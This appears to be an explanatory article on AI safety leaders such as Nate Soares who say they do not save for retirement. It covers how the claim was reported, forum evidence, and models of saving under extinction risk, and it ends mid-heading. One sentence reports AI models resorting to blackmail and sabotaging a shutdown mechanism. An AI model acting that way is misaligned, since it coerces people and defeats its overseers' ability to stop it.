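# AI safety figures who say they do not save for retirement

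## What did the two AI safety leaders say, and how was it reported?

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Nate Soares, who leads one of the field's oldest organisations, has said that he does not save for retirement because he does not expect the world to last that long. Matteo Wong's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, published in the American magazine The Atlantic on 21 August 2025, reported this alongside a related remark by Dan Hendrycks, who leads another safety organisation. "Doomer" is a label, often hostile, for people who think an AI catastrophe is likely. Soares repeated the statement on a podcast in October 2026. By 5 November, at least seven news and finance sites had reported it, and several presented it as a new decision.

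Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has spent years studying how to make advanced AI behave as its makers intend. He worked as an engineer at Microsoft and Google, and left Google for MIRI in 2014, according to Gioino's article in the business magazine Fortune, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026). He and MIRI cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, would almost certainly end human life if it were built with today's methods.

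Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which in spring 2023 published a statement asking the world to take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including, according to Wong, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

A 401(k) is a US retirement account that workers hold through their employer. According to the Department of Labor's *What You Should Know About Your Retirement Plan*, the employer typically deducts the worker's contribution from each paycheck before tax and puts it into an individual account. The account's final value depends on the contributions, the investments and the fees. Some employers also match a percentage of the worker's contributions. Federal law does not require employers to offer a plan. A worker who withdraws money before age 59½ generally owes income tax and may also owe a penalty,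 so a 401(k) makes most sense for someone who expects to be alive and need money many years from now.

### The Atlantic article of August 2025

Wong's article opens by reporting that Soares "doesn't set aside money for his 401(k)". Soares said, "I just don't expect the world to be around." Wong then described a similar rationale from Hendrycks, who expected a world in which "everything is fully automated" by the time he could draw on any retirement funds, with the condition "if we're around."

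Soares was talking about the end of the world, whereas Hendrycks first described a world in which machines do all the work, then doubted whether people would be there to see it. Full automation could make savings pointless without anybody dying. Elon Musk made an argument of that kind in January 2026. According to Vinay Patel's summary in Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026), Musk argued that AI, robotics and energy would bring such abundance that retirement savings could become irrelevant within 10 or 20 years. It is unclear whether Hendrycks had anything like this in mind, since Wong quotes only the two fragments. He had discussed automation before, though. In Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), he described computer science students who saw what ChatGPT could do with programming languages and drew conclusions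 about their own careers.

Wong also does not quote Hendrycks as saying that he saves nothing. Hendrycks's published statement is about the future, whereas Soares's is about his own conduct. The phrase "similar rationale" suggests that Hendrycks doesn't save either, but someone can have a reason to think saving is futile and still have retirement contributions deducted from their pay.

Wong used the two anecdotes to introduce a story about the mood among people who warn of AI catastrophe. He wrote that in 2025 they were moving toward "a sort of fatalism", and he quoted Soares: "We've run out of time." Soares meant time to put adequate technical safeguards in place. He had not given up entirely, and told Wong that he now cared much more about "awareness raising" than about research.

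### The podcast of October 2026

Fourteen months later, Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, interviewed Soares on his podcast, *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*. Wong had paraphrased Soares's statement about saving, but Gioino transcribed his words from the podcast: "I do not save for retirement right now." Soares said he still had a 401(k) from his time at Google, "but I haven't contributed for a decade."

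Thompson asked Soares whether he put the chance that humans would be gone in ten years above 50%. "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point," Soares replied, and said that this was how it looked to him. Thompson chose the 50% threshold, so the answer shows only that Soares's estimate was above it, and it could have been 55% or 95%.

He went on to say, "I don't think it's inevitable." Rob Thubron quoted more of that passage in TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026), including the claim that people "could absolutely still stop this race" to the very dangerous sort of AI. Soares wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI systems and favour narrow uses such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars. He could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if those centres had a real chance of producing a superintelligence.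 On how to live in the meantime, he adapted C. S. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that if the atomic bomb came, it should find people playing tennis and not cowering. In Soares's version, people should be lobbying for nonproliferation treaties.

"More than 50%" may seem mild from the coauthor of a book with that title. The two claims answer different questions, however. The book's near-certainty is conditional: *if* someone builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone dies. The podcast figure covers the next ten years whatever happens, including the chance that governments stop the work or that it takes longer than expected. Leaving other causes aside, the relation is roughly

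P(extinction within ten years) ≈ P(superintelligence within ten years) × P(extinction, given superintelligence).

If the last term were 95%, for example, the product would exceed 50% once the chance of a superintelligence within the decade passed about 53%. So a person can be almost sure of what a superintelligence would do and still be far from sure that one is coming soon. Soares's chess comparison on the podcast likewise expressed confidence about how a game would end once it had begun. He said that if he played Magnus Carlsen, he would be sure of the result but less sure which piece would deliver checkmate.

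He also distinguished himself from people who worry mainly about AI taking jobs. "I am not really an AI job apocalypse guy," he told Thompson. "I'm an AI kills all humans guy." Hendrycks's remark to Wong started from automation, which is another reason not to equate the two men's statements.

### How old is the decision?

The natural reading of Soares's words is that he did not save for retirement in the decade from October 2016 to October 2026. He had therefore gone about six years without saving when ChatGPT came out in 2022 and made AI risk a subject of ordinary conversation. "A decade" may be a round number for the twelve years since he left Google, which would mean he had not saved since 2014.

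That makes the anecdote an odd opening for an article about alarm growing in 2025. It also means the odds he gave Thompson cannot be what persuaded him to stop. He was describing how things looked "at this point", and neither Wong nor Gioino reports what odds he would have given in 2016. The reason on record is what he told Wong, that he does not expect the world to be around, with no date or percentage given.

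The Google account is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Soares could not have kept paying into it after leaving Google. Contributions to a 401(k) come out of an employee's pay. On BenefitsLink, a forum for benefit plan administrators, a contributor to *An oldie but goodie severance pay as a source of 401k deferrals* (2005) quoted a 1999 answer from the Internal Revenue Service that a participant "MUST be an employee in order to defer", meaning to put pay into the plan. Treasury regulations now allow a short grace period. The State of Minnesota (2024), in explaining the regulations for its own public-sector plans, says this period lasts until 2½ months after the person leaves or the end of that calendar year, whichever is later. Those plans are not 401(k)s, but 401(k) contributions depend on the same definition of pay, as another practitioner noted in the BenefitsLink thread *Terminated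 employee on severance* (2020).

Fidelity, an investment firm that runs many such plans, says in *What happens to your 401(k) when you leave a job* that departing workers can leave their savings in the plan if it permits this. They can then keep managing the investments but cannot add money.

Someone who left Google in 2014 could therefore have made their last contribution from Google pay no later than mid-March 2015. By the time of the podcast, Soares's account would have gone more than eleven years without a contribution even if he had thought AI harmless. The same would be true for many people who changed jobs that year and never moved their balance.

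The sentence before it, "I do not save for retirement right now," matters more because it covers any account, including a plan at his present employer or an individual retirement account, which doesn't require an employer. Neither Wong nor Gioino reports whether MIRI offers staff a 401(k) or a match.

If Soares meant "for a decade" to apply only to the Google account, the phrase does not establish when he stopped saving in general. The broader reading seems likelier, because he gave the detail directly after saying that he does not save, as an illustration. Either way, he had told Wong by August 2025 that he did not save, so he was not announcing a new decision on the podcast.

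### From quotation to headline

In the same month, the technology news site Futurism ran Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, based on Wong's opening, under the label "AI Death Cult". The article presented one man's stated habit and another man's remark as a trend among "AI experts". It also said Hendrycks expected humanity to be gone by his retirement, leaving out his mention of automation and his "if".

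Wong had called the two rationales similar, so a writer in a hurry could have attributed the first man's reason to Hendrycks. A user called FUN HOG then reposted the whole article on DEV Community, a site for programmers, and at least one other technology site rewrote it with the error about Hendrycks intact. All three versions drew on the same few lines in The Atlantic, but a reader who saw the claim in three places might have taken the repetition for confirmation.

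In October 2026 the overstatement was mostly in the headlines, so anyone who saw only a link got the stronger claim. Wilkins (2026), in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*, again for Futurism, reported that Soares thinks extinction is more likely than not and quoted the line about its not being inevitable. But the headline describes Soares as "so sure" of death, and Futurism's summary for search results and link previews cites "the certainty of an AI apocalypse". *A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity* (Esposito, 2026), published a day later by the personal-finance site Moneywise, has the same contradiction between its headline and its page description, which puts the odds at "over 50%".

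"So sure" has some basis. Soares is close to sure about what a superintelligence would do, and an editor might reasonably infer great confidence from the fact that he doesn't save for retirement. But that inference depends on how sure a person has to be before saving stops making sense, and Soares did not say in the quoted exchange. Futurism's headline also uses the word "says", which attributes the sureness to Soares himself.

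The other common error is to present the choice as recent. Thubron wrote that Soares had "revealed" it to Thompson. IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* (2026) had a headline that joined the forecast to the choice with "so", as though the forecast had just led to the choice. Wilkins could have corrected this in his own article, which linked to Futurism's piece from the year before and complained that Soares's warnings were starting to "play on a loop".

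| Subject | Original wording | Retold wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who does not save | Soares "doesn't set aside money for his 401(k)" (Wong) | "Some researchers have given up saving for their retirement" (Tangermann) |
| Hendrycks's expectation | "everything is fully automated", "if we're around" (Wong) | "expecting humanity to no longer be around by his retirement" (Tangermann) |
| Soares's confidence, 2025 | "I just don't expect the world to be around" (Wong) | AI "has already guaranteed the final nail in humanity's coffin" (Tangermann) |
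| Soares's confidence, 2026 | "More than 50%"; "I don't think it's inevitable" (Gioino) | "So Sure We're All Going to Die" (Wilkins); "so sure AI will destroy humanity" (Esposito) |
| When he stopped | "I haven't contributed for a decade" (Gioino) | "stops saving" (TechSpot); "Stops 401(k) Contributions" (Tech Times UK); "So He's Stopped Saving" (IBTimes UK) |

Fortune's headline gets the decade right but uses a quote out of context. It says that Soares has not added to his 401(k) *because* he is an "AI kills all humans guy". In Gioino's article, Soares does not give that as his reason for not saving. He uses the phrase while discussing public concern over jobs, to explain that extinction worries him more than unemployment does. The headline probably still represents his view fairly, given what he had told Wong.

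By 5 November, coverage had turned to personal finance advice. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement*, written for the financial site 24/7 Wall St., discussed Soares's choice alongside the average retiree's Social Security payment of $2,095 and warned readers that they would lose their employer match if they stopped saving. The article's opening summary describes him as convinced that humanity "may not last that long", which is closer to his words than most of the October headlines were. The warning about the match is sound advice for readers whose employers offer one, but it does not apply to the account Soares described, because he left Google in 2014 and Google does not match former employees' contributions.

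## Have other people who worry about AI stopped saving?

A few say they have. Others have cut back, and several people in the same online discussions say they still pay into a pension. Almost all the evidence comes from forum posts and one set of press interviews from 2023. No known survey of AI safety workers asks about retirement saving, so the share who have stopped is unknown.

### A pension story from London

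The most sweeping claim appears in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with one's money and career. The writer recalls talking to an alignment researcher, someone who studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, at a party in London in the summer of 2022. The researcher said that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it.

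If that were reliable, it would be stronger evidence than any single person's statement, because it covers a whole organisation. But the writer heard it from one employee and does not name the employer. The essay came out more than a year after the party, and the writer warned that its stories were only as true as a "so so" memory could make them. The researcher may also have been speaking loosely, since few people know what all their colleagues pay into their pensions.

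People in this field have also misjudged what their colleagues believe. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally did not expect artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can, within five years. They wrongly predicted that their research community did expect it. Opinions may well have shifted since then, but the man in the kitchen could have made the same mistake and thought his colleagues expected powerful AI sooner than they did.

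Even if he was right, staff on the minimum pension are still saving something. British employers automatically enrol most workers at a minimum rate unless they opt out, so these staff may simply have kept the default. According to the essay's title, though, nobody in the organisation contributes anything. The headlines about Soares similarly went further than the articles beneath them.

The writer spent the next few weeks wondering whether to pay less into their own pension, and was still wondering in June 2023. The essay does not say what they decided.

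Several readers replied with what they did themselves. One wrote only, "Datapoint: I put money in my pension." Another was still saving in various ways, including through a pension. A third regretted any money they had put into their "super", the Australian equivalent, because the previous week's news, mainly Google's Gemini 1.5 model and to a lesser extent OpenAI's video generator Sora, had made them confident about where AI was heading. They said their middle estimate of when powerful AI would arrive had not changed much, but they now thought it less likely to take a very long time, which is when an ordinary pension would be most useful. They did not say they had stopped contributing.

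### Press interviews from 2023

Hendrycks is the best-documented case after Soares, but he gave a quite different reason. Marketplace reported in May 2023 that he did not pay into a 401(k), a point that Wong's later article left unclear. He wanted to be financially prepared for an armed conflict involving AI or some other disaster, and he did not want his money locked away. "I would want that to be more liquid," he said.

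Someone with that reason might still save a good deal in an account they could empty at short notice. So the interview shows only that Hendrycks was avoiding one kind of account in 2023, not that he had stopped saving. Two years later, he gave Wong a separate reason, which was full automation. Neither article quotes him on what he saves elsewhere.

Marketplace also interviewed Sharon Korinek, who used to do senior finance work for private companies. She and her husband Anton, a University of Virginia economist who studies AI, had two children, then aged 8 and 6. Opening a 529 plan, a US savings account for college costs, felt absurd to them because they expected AI to become smarter than most people. "Our kids aren't going to college," she said. The couple were also taking an extra, "very expensive" holiday that year, which they could afford partly because they were not saving for college.

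The Korineks did change their behaviour, but they were picturing a future in which their children were alive and a degree no longer paid off. Joshua Clymer had a similar outlook. He was spending part of a gap year from Columbia University at Hendrycks's organisation and did not think he would go back, since he expected AI to replace most jobs within two decades. He also worried about extinction. He gave up his degree, but the article does not mention his savings.

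According to the article's introduction, 401(k)s feel pointless to some people who expect AI to transform society. Hendrycks is the only person whose 401(k) the article mentions, and he complained that he would not be able to access the money. Everyone the reporter spoke to who expected an AI revolution admitted that they might be wrong.

### What people say on the forums

Forum users often discuss how their timelines (their estimates of when transformative AI or superintelligence will arrive) have changed the way they live. One such discussion, from around 2022, is *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* on LessWrong, a site about reasoning and AI where many people in AI safety post. The answers about money varied widely.

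One person had reduced their 401(k) contributions because they could not touch the money for almost four decades, and had put more into nearer-term investments, so their total saving may not have fallen. A programmer who had been "an early-retirement fanatic", with an extremely high savings rate, now spent more but may still have been saving more than most people. Another respondent expected everybody to be dead soon and saw no point in "cryonics, retirement planning, etc." (Cryonics is freezing bodies after death in the hope of reviving them later.) The respondent's view is close to Soares's position, although they did not mention any account they had stopped paying into.

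Others kept saving. One considered dropping a plan to earn money and retire early, but the idea made them anxious, and they decided they would feel better with a "nest egg". They still planned to take a long-postponed trip to Thailand. A recently qualified doctor in India thought it more likely than not that they would be dead by their forties, odds similar to those Soares gave Thompson in 2026. The doctor was still careful with money, in case AI took most people's jobs for some years without killing anyone, or arrived later than expected.

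Optimism about AI, as well as the expectation of dying from it, could make saving seem less useful. One respondent, who put the odds of an acceptable outcome at about 94%, saw little point in preparing personally beyond holding a broad index fund. The fund would matter only if AI turned out safe, governments paid people little or no basic income, shares still produced returns and money was still useful.

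Many of these people did not work in AI safety. They included the doctor, the programmer and a retired software manager who was nearly seventy. Another was moving from particle physics into alignment research. The discussion is better evidence about LessWrong's readers than about the staff of organisations like Soares's.

The clearest statement of having stopped comes from a similar discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one person wrote that they had opted out of workplace retirement and pension schemes. They gave no figures and did not say whether they saved in some other way. Another participant wrote, "I am still saving for retirement," although their timelines had shortened by about twenty years in a few months. They compared the experience to receiving a terminal diagnosis and had sought counselling. They were moving their career into AI, donating only to efforts to reduce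 existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), spending more freely and throwing more parties.

The counselling case suggests that people can keep saving for retirement and still believe what they say about AI. This person had changed their work, donations and social life, but kept paying into their pension. Elsewhere on LessWrong, a 34-year-old said they would save some money, but less than they would have a few years earlier. In a discussion about investing, one person was paying the maximum into their retirement accounts and another was still doing "some retirement saving".

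*How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a March 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that "many people have suggested" saving nothing for retirement if one expects transformative AI soon, but it does not report how many people had acted on the suggestion. It also says that most people are not thinking about AI timelines at all. The post itself advises saving less than usual rather than stopping.

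On 18 November 2026, three weeks after Gioino reported Soares's podcast remarks, the LessWrong user Annapurna (2026) asked in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* whether anyone had stopped saving, was working less or was getting through a bucket list before superintelligence arrived. The first two replies favoured continuing to save. StanislavKrym argued that people who feared AI would create a permanent underclass had a reason to try to stay out of it rather than spend their savings. Ustice, who was trying to be more careful with money, wrote that even someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years needed a plan for the 20% chance of surviving.

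Ustice is one more person who saves. The other person who replied argued for saving but didn't say whether they do it themselves. Two replies are too few to show that the answer to Annapurna's question is no, but if it were normal on LessWrong to stop saving, it would be a little surprising for the first two people who answered to both argue against it.

### Why nobody knows the share

The nearest survey covers US workers in general rather than people in AI safety, and the fear it measures is losing a job to AI. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (2026), by Cecelia Chapleau, Daniel Cooper and Rees Hagler, uses answers from employed people in a nationally representative US panel of about 1,300 household heads. The share of these workers who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year rose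 from 11% in December 2024 to 21% a year later. Workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect to save less, after adjusting for income and other differences between respondents.

Economists would usually predict the reverse, since people who fear losing income have a reason to save while they can. The three researchers suggest that some of the worried workers may already have been short of money, or expected to be. Rising costs did matter. In 2025, 35% of workers who could afford less than the year before expected to save less, compared with 11% of those who could afford the same. Workers could have cut their saving for these reasons without doubting that they will live to retire. The survey measured what people expected to do with their earnings in general. It did not track whether they went on to save less, or cover retirement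 accounts specifically.

Counting forum replies cannot fill the gap, because people choose whether to answer. Suppose that 1,000 people read a discussion about AI and retirement, and that 50 of them, or 5%, have stopped saving. Having something unusual to tell, one in five of those 50 replies. Only one in fifty of the other 950 bothers. The discussion then contains 10 replies from people who have stopped and 19 from people who have not, and a reader who counts them will conclude that about a third have stopped. In general,

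share among replies = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*),

where *s* is the true share who have stopped, *a* is the chance that one of them replies and *b* is the chance that anyone else does. To work back from the replies to *s*, one would need to know how *a* compares with *b*, and nobody does.

These discussions could also undercount people who have stopped saving, since they may prefer not to say so where an employer or a relative could read it, or may have tired of the subject. In the pension discussion, the essay's title more or less encouraged replies from people who did contribute. The audience was also self-selected in all these cases, because someone who thinks powerful AI is a century away has little reason to open a discussion about what to do before it arrives.

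Press coverage has a stronger bias. Reporters have no reason to write about someone who worries about AI and pays into a pension every month, but several news sites covered Soares's single remark.

To settle the question, a survey would need to try to reach everyone on the staff lists of AI safety organisations, including people with no interest in the subject. It would have to distinguish people who save nothing from those who contribute only the default minimum and those who, like Hendrycks in 2023, keep their money out of locked accounts. It would also need answers from people of similar age and pay in other fields, because many people in their twenties save little for retirement for reasons unrelated to AI.

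## Does expecting an AI catastrophe make it reasonable not to save?

Expecting an AI catastrophe makes it reasonable to save much less. Saving nothing is harder to justify, because even a small chance of growing old in a world that still uses money is worth some preparation. Saving nothing makes the most sense for people who already have something else to live on.

In *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, Yaari (1965) studied how people should spend and save when they do not know how long they will live. In Yaari's model, which Milevsky (2011) restates in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality*, spending brings satisfaction only while the consumer is alive, so the satisfaction from spending a dollar in thirty years is weighted by the chance of living that long. A risk of death therefore acts like extra impatience, which economists represent in much the same way,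 by giving later satisfaction a little less weight for each year of delay.

In a rough calculation, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) sets ordinary impatience, the preference for consuming now rather than later, at 1% a year. A 50% risk of extinction per decade would add about 7 percentage points to that.

*On Uncertain Lifetimes* (Barro and Friedman, 1977) showed that the risk of dying gives people no reason to favour spending now over spending later if they can buy fairly priced life insurance and annuities (contracts that pay an income for life). Suppose that 100 people each put $100 into a fund for their old age, and half of them die before collecting. Ignoring interest, each survivor gets $200, which makes up for the 50% chance of getting nothing. This does not work for extinction, because either all 100 people survive and get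 their own $100 back, or they all die. The fund never has dead members' money to share among survivors.

### How much to save

A worker earns income *y*, saves *s* and spends the rest. Each saved dollar grows to *R* dollars by retirement, when the worker also has other income *b*, such as a state pension. Let *p* be the probability of being alive in a world where private savings still matter. This probability excludes futures in which everyone is dead and futures so rich that nobody needs savings. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, make a similar point about bonds, whose payments could be worthless to investors in either case.

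The worker chooses *s* to maximise

ln(*y* − *s*) + *βp* ln(*Rs* + *b*),

where *β* is the weight on retirement compared with working life. The logarithm means that each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before, and that having nothing at all to live on is infinitely bad. At the best level of saving, moving one more dollar into retirement would gain as much as it lost:

1/(*y* − *s*) = *βpR*/(*Rs* + *b*).

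Solving for *s*, and not allowing it to go below zero, gives

*s* = max(0, (*βpRy* − *b*) / (*R*(1 + *βp*))).

With *y* = 100, *β* = 0.25 and *R* = 2, the worker should save these amounts:

| *p* | Saving if *b* = 0 | Saving if *b* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 11.1 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 0 |

High risk cuts saving sharply, but a worker with no other income in retirement still saves something however small *p* gets. If the worker will have other retirement income *b*, saving stops once *p* falls to *b*/(*βRy*), which is 0.2 when *b* is 10. Existing savings have the same effect as a pension, since they will also be available in retirement.

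Soares told Thompson that he put the chance of not having another decade at more than 50%, but that alone does not give a value for *p*. Suppose, as an illustration and not as his forecast, that the risk were 50% in every decade. The chance of surviving thirty years would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, and a worker with *b* = 10 should save nothing. Suppose instead that the whole danger fell in the first decade, perhaps because governments permanently stopped the dangerous work after that. The chance of surviving thirty years would be 50%, and if savings kept their value, the same worker should save 6.7, about two-fifths of the normal amount.

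The answer also depends on how much the worker fears being poor. Economists measure this with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. Andrews and Farboodi use 2 in one of their calculations. With a coefficient of 2 and *b* = 10, the worker should stop saving only when *p* falls to 0.02, and should still save 6.7 at *p* = 0.125. So one person could sensibly stop saving while another with the same pension and the same beliefs about AI carried on.

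David Denkenberger, whose March 2025 forum post advised saving less than usual, proposed a simpler rule. Under it, people estimate the probability that transformative AI will *not* have arrived by the time they plan to retire, and save that percentage of what they would normally have saved. At 50%, a worker who would otherwise save 20 saves 10, close to the 11.1 in the table. Denkenberger said that people might want to save somewhat more than his rule implies. For the worker with *b* = 10, however, the rule already gives more than the model does, 8 compared with 6.7.

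A bigger difference is that the rule gives no weight to futures in which transformative AI arrives and people still need their savings. Denkenberger acknowledged that such futures are possible, for instance if governments paid too little basic income or none at all. He made exceptions for people who expect to lose their jobs to automation soon and for those with a generous employer match. He added that most of his readers were young and could reconsider later.

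### The case for using a retirement account anyway

Jeff Kaufman, who is building an early-warning system for engineered pandemics, argued that people who expect AI to change everything should usually still use retirement accounts. He first made this argument in a comment on the pension essay, then expanded it in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024). He was answering people who save but keep their money in ordinary accounts because they expect AI to bring either riches or death. Hendrycks gave a similar reason in 2023, saying he wanted money he could get at quickly.

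Kaufman compared an ordinary investment account with a Roth 401(k), into which workers pay money that has already been taxed so that they can take it out tax-free in retirement. His argument rested partly on US rules as he described them in 2024:

- The employer may match contributions.
- Savers can get at the money earlier than many people think. They can move it into a Roth individual retirement account and withdraw their own contributions without tax or penalty. After five years there are also ways to take out the investment gains, including a series of regular payments.
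- Roughly the first $1.5 million is safe in a bankruptcy, and someone who loses a lawsuit keeps their 401(k).
- Means tests for public benefits generally ignore retirement accounts.

He also warned that some ways to withdraw money early require the employer's permission or leaving the job, and that the accounts do not suit money a person will need soon, such as a deposit on a house.

A retirement account's protection from creditors could be useful if AI disrupts the economy but kills nobody. If everyone is dead, neither a retirement account nor an ordinary one is any use. Kaufman's argument is therefore stronger against people who save in an ordinary account than against people who would rather spend the money now.

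The match is the exception, because it can pay off even for someone who never expects to retire. Suppose an employer matches contributions to a traditional 401(k) dollar for dollar, so that $1,000 from the worker becomes $2,000. If the worker later withdraws it all early, paying 25% income tax and a 10% penalty, $1,300 remains. Taking the $1,000 as pay would have left $750 after income tax. However, the worker may have to change jobs to get the money out, and some employers take back part of the match from people who leave within a few years. In the model, a match of this size halves the value of *p* at which the worker with *b* = 10 stops saving, from 0.2 to 0.1.

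### If people survive

Elon Musk argues from abundance, not catastrophe. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, he said that saving for retirement "won't matter" because everyone would have enough income to buy whatever they wanted. In the model, Musk's forecast lowers *p*, as a forecast of extinction would.

Allison Schrager replied in a Bloomberg column, *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026), which Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished in full. Schrager argued that if AI resembled railways or electricity, share prices would rise, but probably not by enough to make up for how little Americans save. If it were more powerful, it might cure cancer, which would give people more years of retirement to pay for. They would still want human carers, whose wages would probably rise. If AI disappointed investors, the market could fall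 and take years to recover.

Schrager agreed that nobody would need savings if AI killed everyone, but called this "certainly not a possibility that should dictate anyone's retirement strategy". That is sensible advice for people who share Schrager's view that extinction is far less likely than the other outcomes. But it gives someone with Soares's odds no reason to start saving, because Schrager does not argue in the column that those odds are wrong.

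An adviser writing for Fox News objected that somebody will still own the AI platforms and collect the profits, so the gains may not reach everyone. Some economists think AI could make savings even more important than they are today. Trammell and Patel note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that tools have always needed workers. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so as capital accumulates, its returns fall and wages rise. They argue that if robots could do all the work, an extra robot would need no extra worker, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital, who have historically received 20% to 40% of it in rich countries. Almost all wealth would eventually belong to whoever was wealthiest when the change came, or to their heirs, unless governments taxed and redistributed it.

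Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital accumulation would wipe out labour's share in this way only if the return on capital stayed high forever, however much capital people built up. A shortage of land could prevent that. But even if labour's share did not disappear, savings would become valuable to a worker whose own wages fell below the cost of living for some years.

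The fear that AI will end a career early can justify saving *more* than normal, even at a fairly high risk of extinction. If it did, savings would have to cover many more years, which in the model means a larger *β*. If *β* rises from 0.25 to 1, *p* stays at 0.5 and the worker has no other income, the worker should save 33 out of 100, compared with 20 for someone who isn't worried about AI and expects an ordinary retirement.

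Expecting enormous investment returns has a limited effect on how much it makes sense to save. If each dollar grew to $20 by retirement instead of $2, with *p* = 0.1 and *b* = 10, the best level of saving would rise from zero to about 2, but it could not exceed 2.4 however high the return. At such returns a small sum already buys a comfortable old age, and under logarithmic utility, becoming richer still adds little. Someone who wanted the largest possible share of a vastly richer economy would save more.

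Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that compete to build wealth because those that own more when transformative AI arrives will control more AI labour. In the baseline case, they begin by saving around 80% of output. Since they all do the same, none gains a larger share of that labour, and all have less to spend in the meantime. The model leaves out extinction, the possibility that matters most to Soares.

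An ordinary 401(k) may also be a poor way to join this race. The household in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) can buy shares in listed AI companies but not in private ones, so its investments only partly protect it if AI takes over its work. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) warn that people with little saved might be unable to support themselves, and compare remedies governments could provide, such as a basic income, free public services and a stake in the capital for every citizen. If people could count on any of these, they would have less need to save, as with a larger *b*.

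Bond markets might show which motive is stronger. Chow and colleagues argue that expecting either extinction or very rapid growth should make people save less, which would push interest rates up. Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major AI models. Long-term yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. Investors showed no sign of abandoning long-term savings, but the falls could mean several things, including that investors came to think an extreme outcome *less* likely. Maresca has also built a model in which AI speeds up growth and interest rates still fall. The paper's abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

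### Spending the money on reducing the risk

Workers who save less for retirement could put the money towards making a catastrophe less likely, rather than spend it on their own lives today. Denkenberger recommended this for some of what his readers stopped saving. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), conclude that society invests far too little in AI safety.

A purely self-interested person would hardly ever donate for this reason. In a made-up example, a $10,000 donation that reduced the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save about eight lives on average, but barely change the donor's own prospects. The case for giving up a pension to fund safety work therefore depends on caring about other people and on finding work that reduces the risk. Society could also use taxes to correct the shortfall that Growiec and Prettner describe, without anyone giving up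 their retirement savings.

Kaufman has now decided to do this himself. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, he reports that he and his wife, Julia, drew on their savings to donate 81% of their 2025 income. He sees roughly three possible futures. In the first, things go very badly and savings are mostly useless. In the second, the world becomes so wealthy that the couple do not need the money. Their savings would give them a better life only in the third, where AI turns out not to matter much. Both had been making the maximum retirement contributions. He still thinks this often makes sense as a way of protecting savings, but he now thinks they should stop and donate more.

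He thinks disaster is much less likely than Soares does, at least over the short period he considers. He gives about a 10% chance that things go very badly by 2028 and another 10% that they go really well, and asks readers not to put much weight on the numbers. However, the couple can afford to be wrong, because they would have about $1 million left after paying off their house. That money and the rent from parts of the house would together bring in around $100,000 a year before tax. One reader with far smaller savings felt "slight anxiety" at the post, and wondered whether to stop trying to donate more and work on "a more solid retirement plan" instead.

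## Does not saving show sincere belief, or a cult?

Not saving is modest evidence that a person means what they say about AI, but almost no evidence that they belong to a cult. Followers of a doomsday preacher acted as though money would soon be worthless, but two Cold War defence analysts also turned down a generous pension, and Americans who feared nuclear war tended to save less than other Americans.

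Rob Thubron, writing in TechSpot, took not saving as a sign of sincere belief. After quoting Soares's remark that catastrophe was not inevitable, he added that Soares's decision not to save "suggests he expects the worst". The reasoning is that giving up a pension is costly for anyone who expects to grow old, so people will do it only if they believe their own forecast.

The cult reading comes from Futurism, which put the label "AI Death Cult" on Tangermann's 2025 article. The article never explains the label. It describes AI models that resorted to blackmail or sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, and gives a reason to take the warnings seriously. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had recently used a similar phrase, "doomer cult", which Wong quoted in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*. Sacks was attacking people who wanted AI regulated and feared mass job losses. Many of them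 presumably have pensions, and his remark was not about retirement saving.

A year later, Wilkins wrote in Futurism that Soares's warnings were a "schtick" that had won Soares and Yudkowsky media appearances, book deals and access to politicians. This doesn't fit well with the cult label, since a schtick can be performed without the sincere belief expected of cult members.

There is little record of how people on X reacted. The main news articles quote no X posts about Soares's savings, and neither Soares nor Hendrycks is known to have replied to the word "cult".

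### Two analysts who turned down a pension

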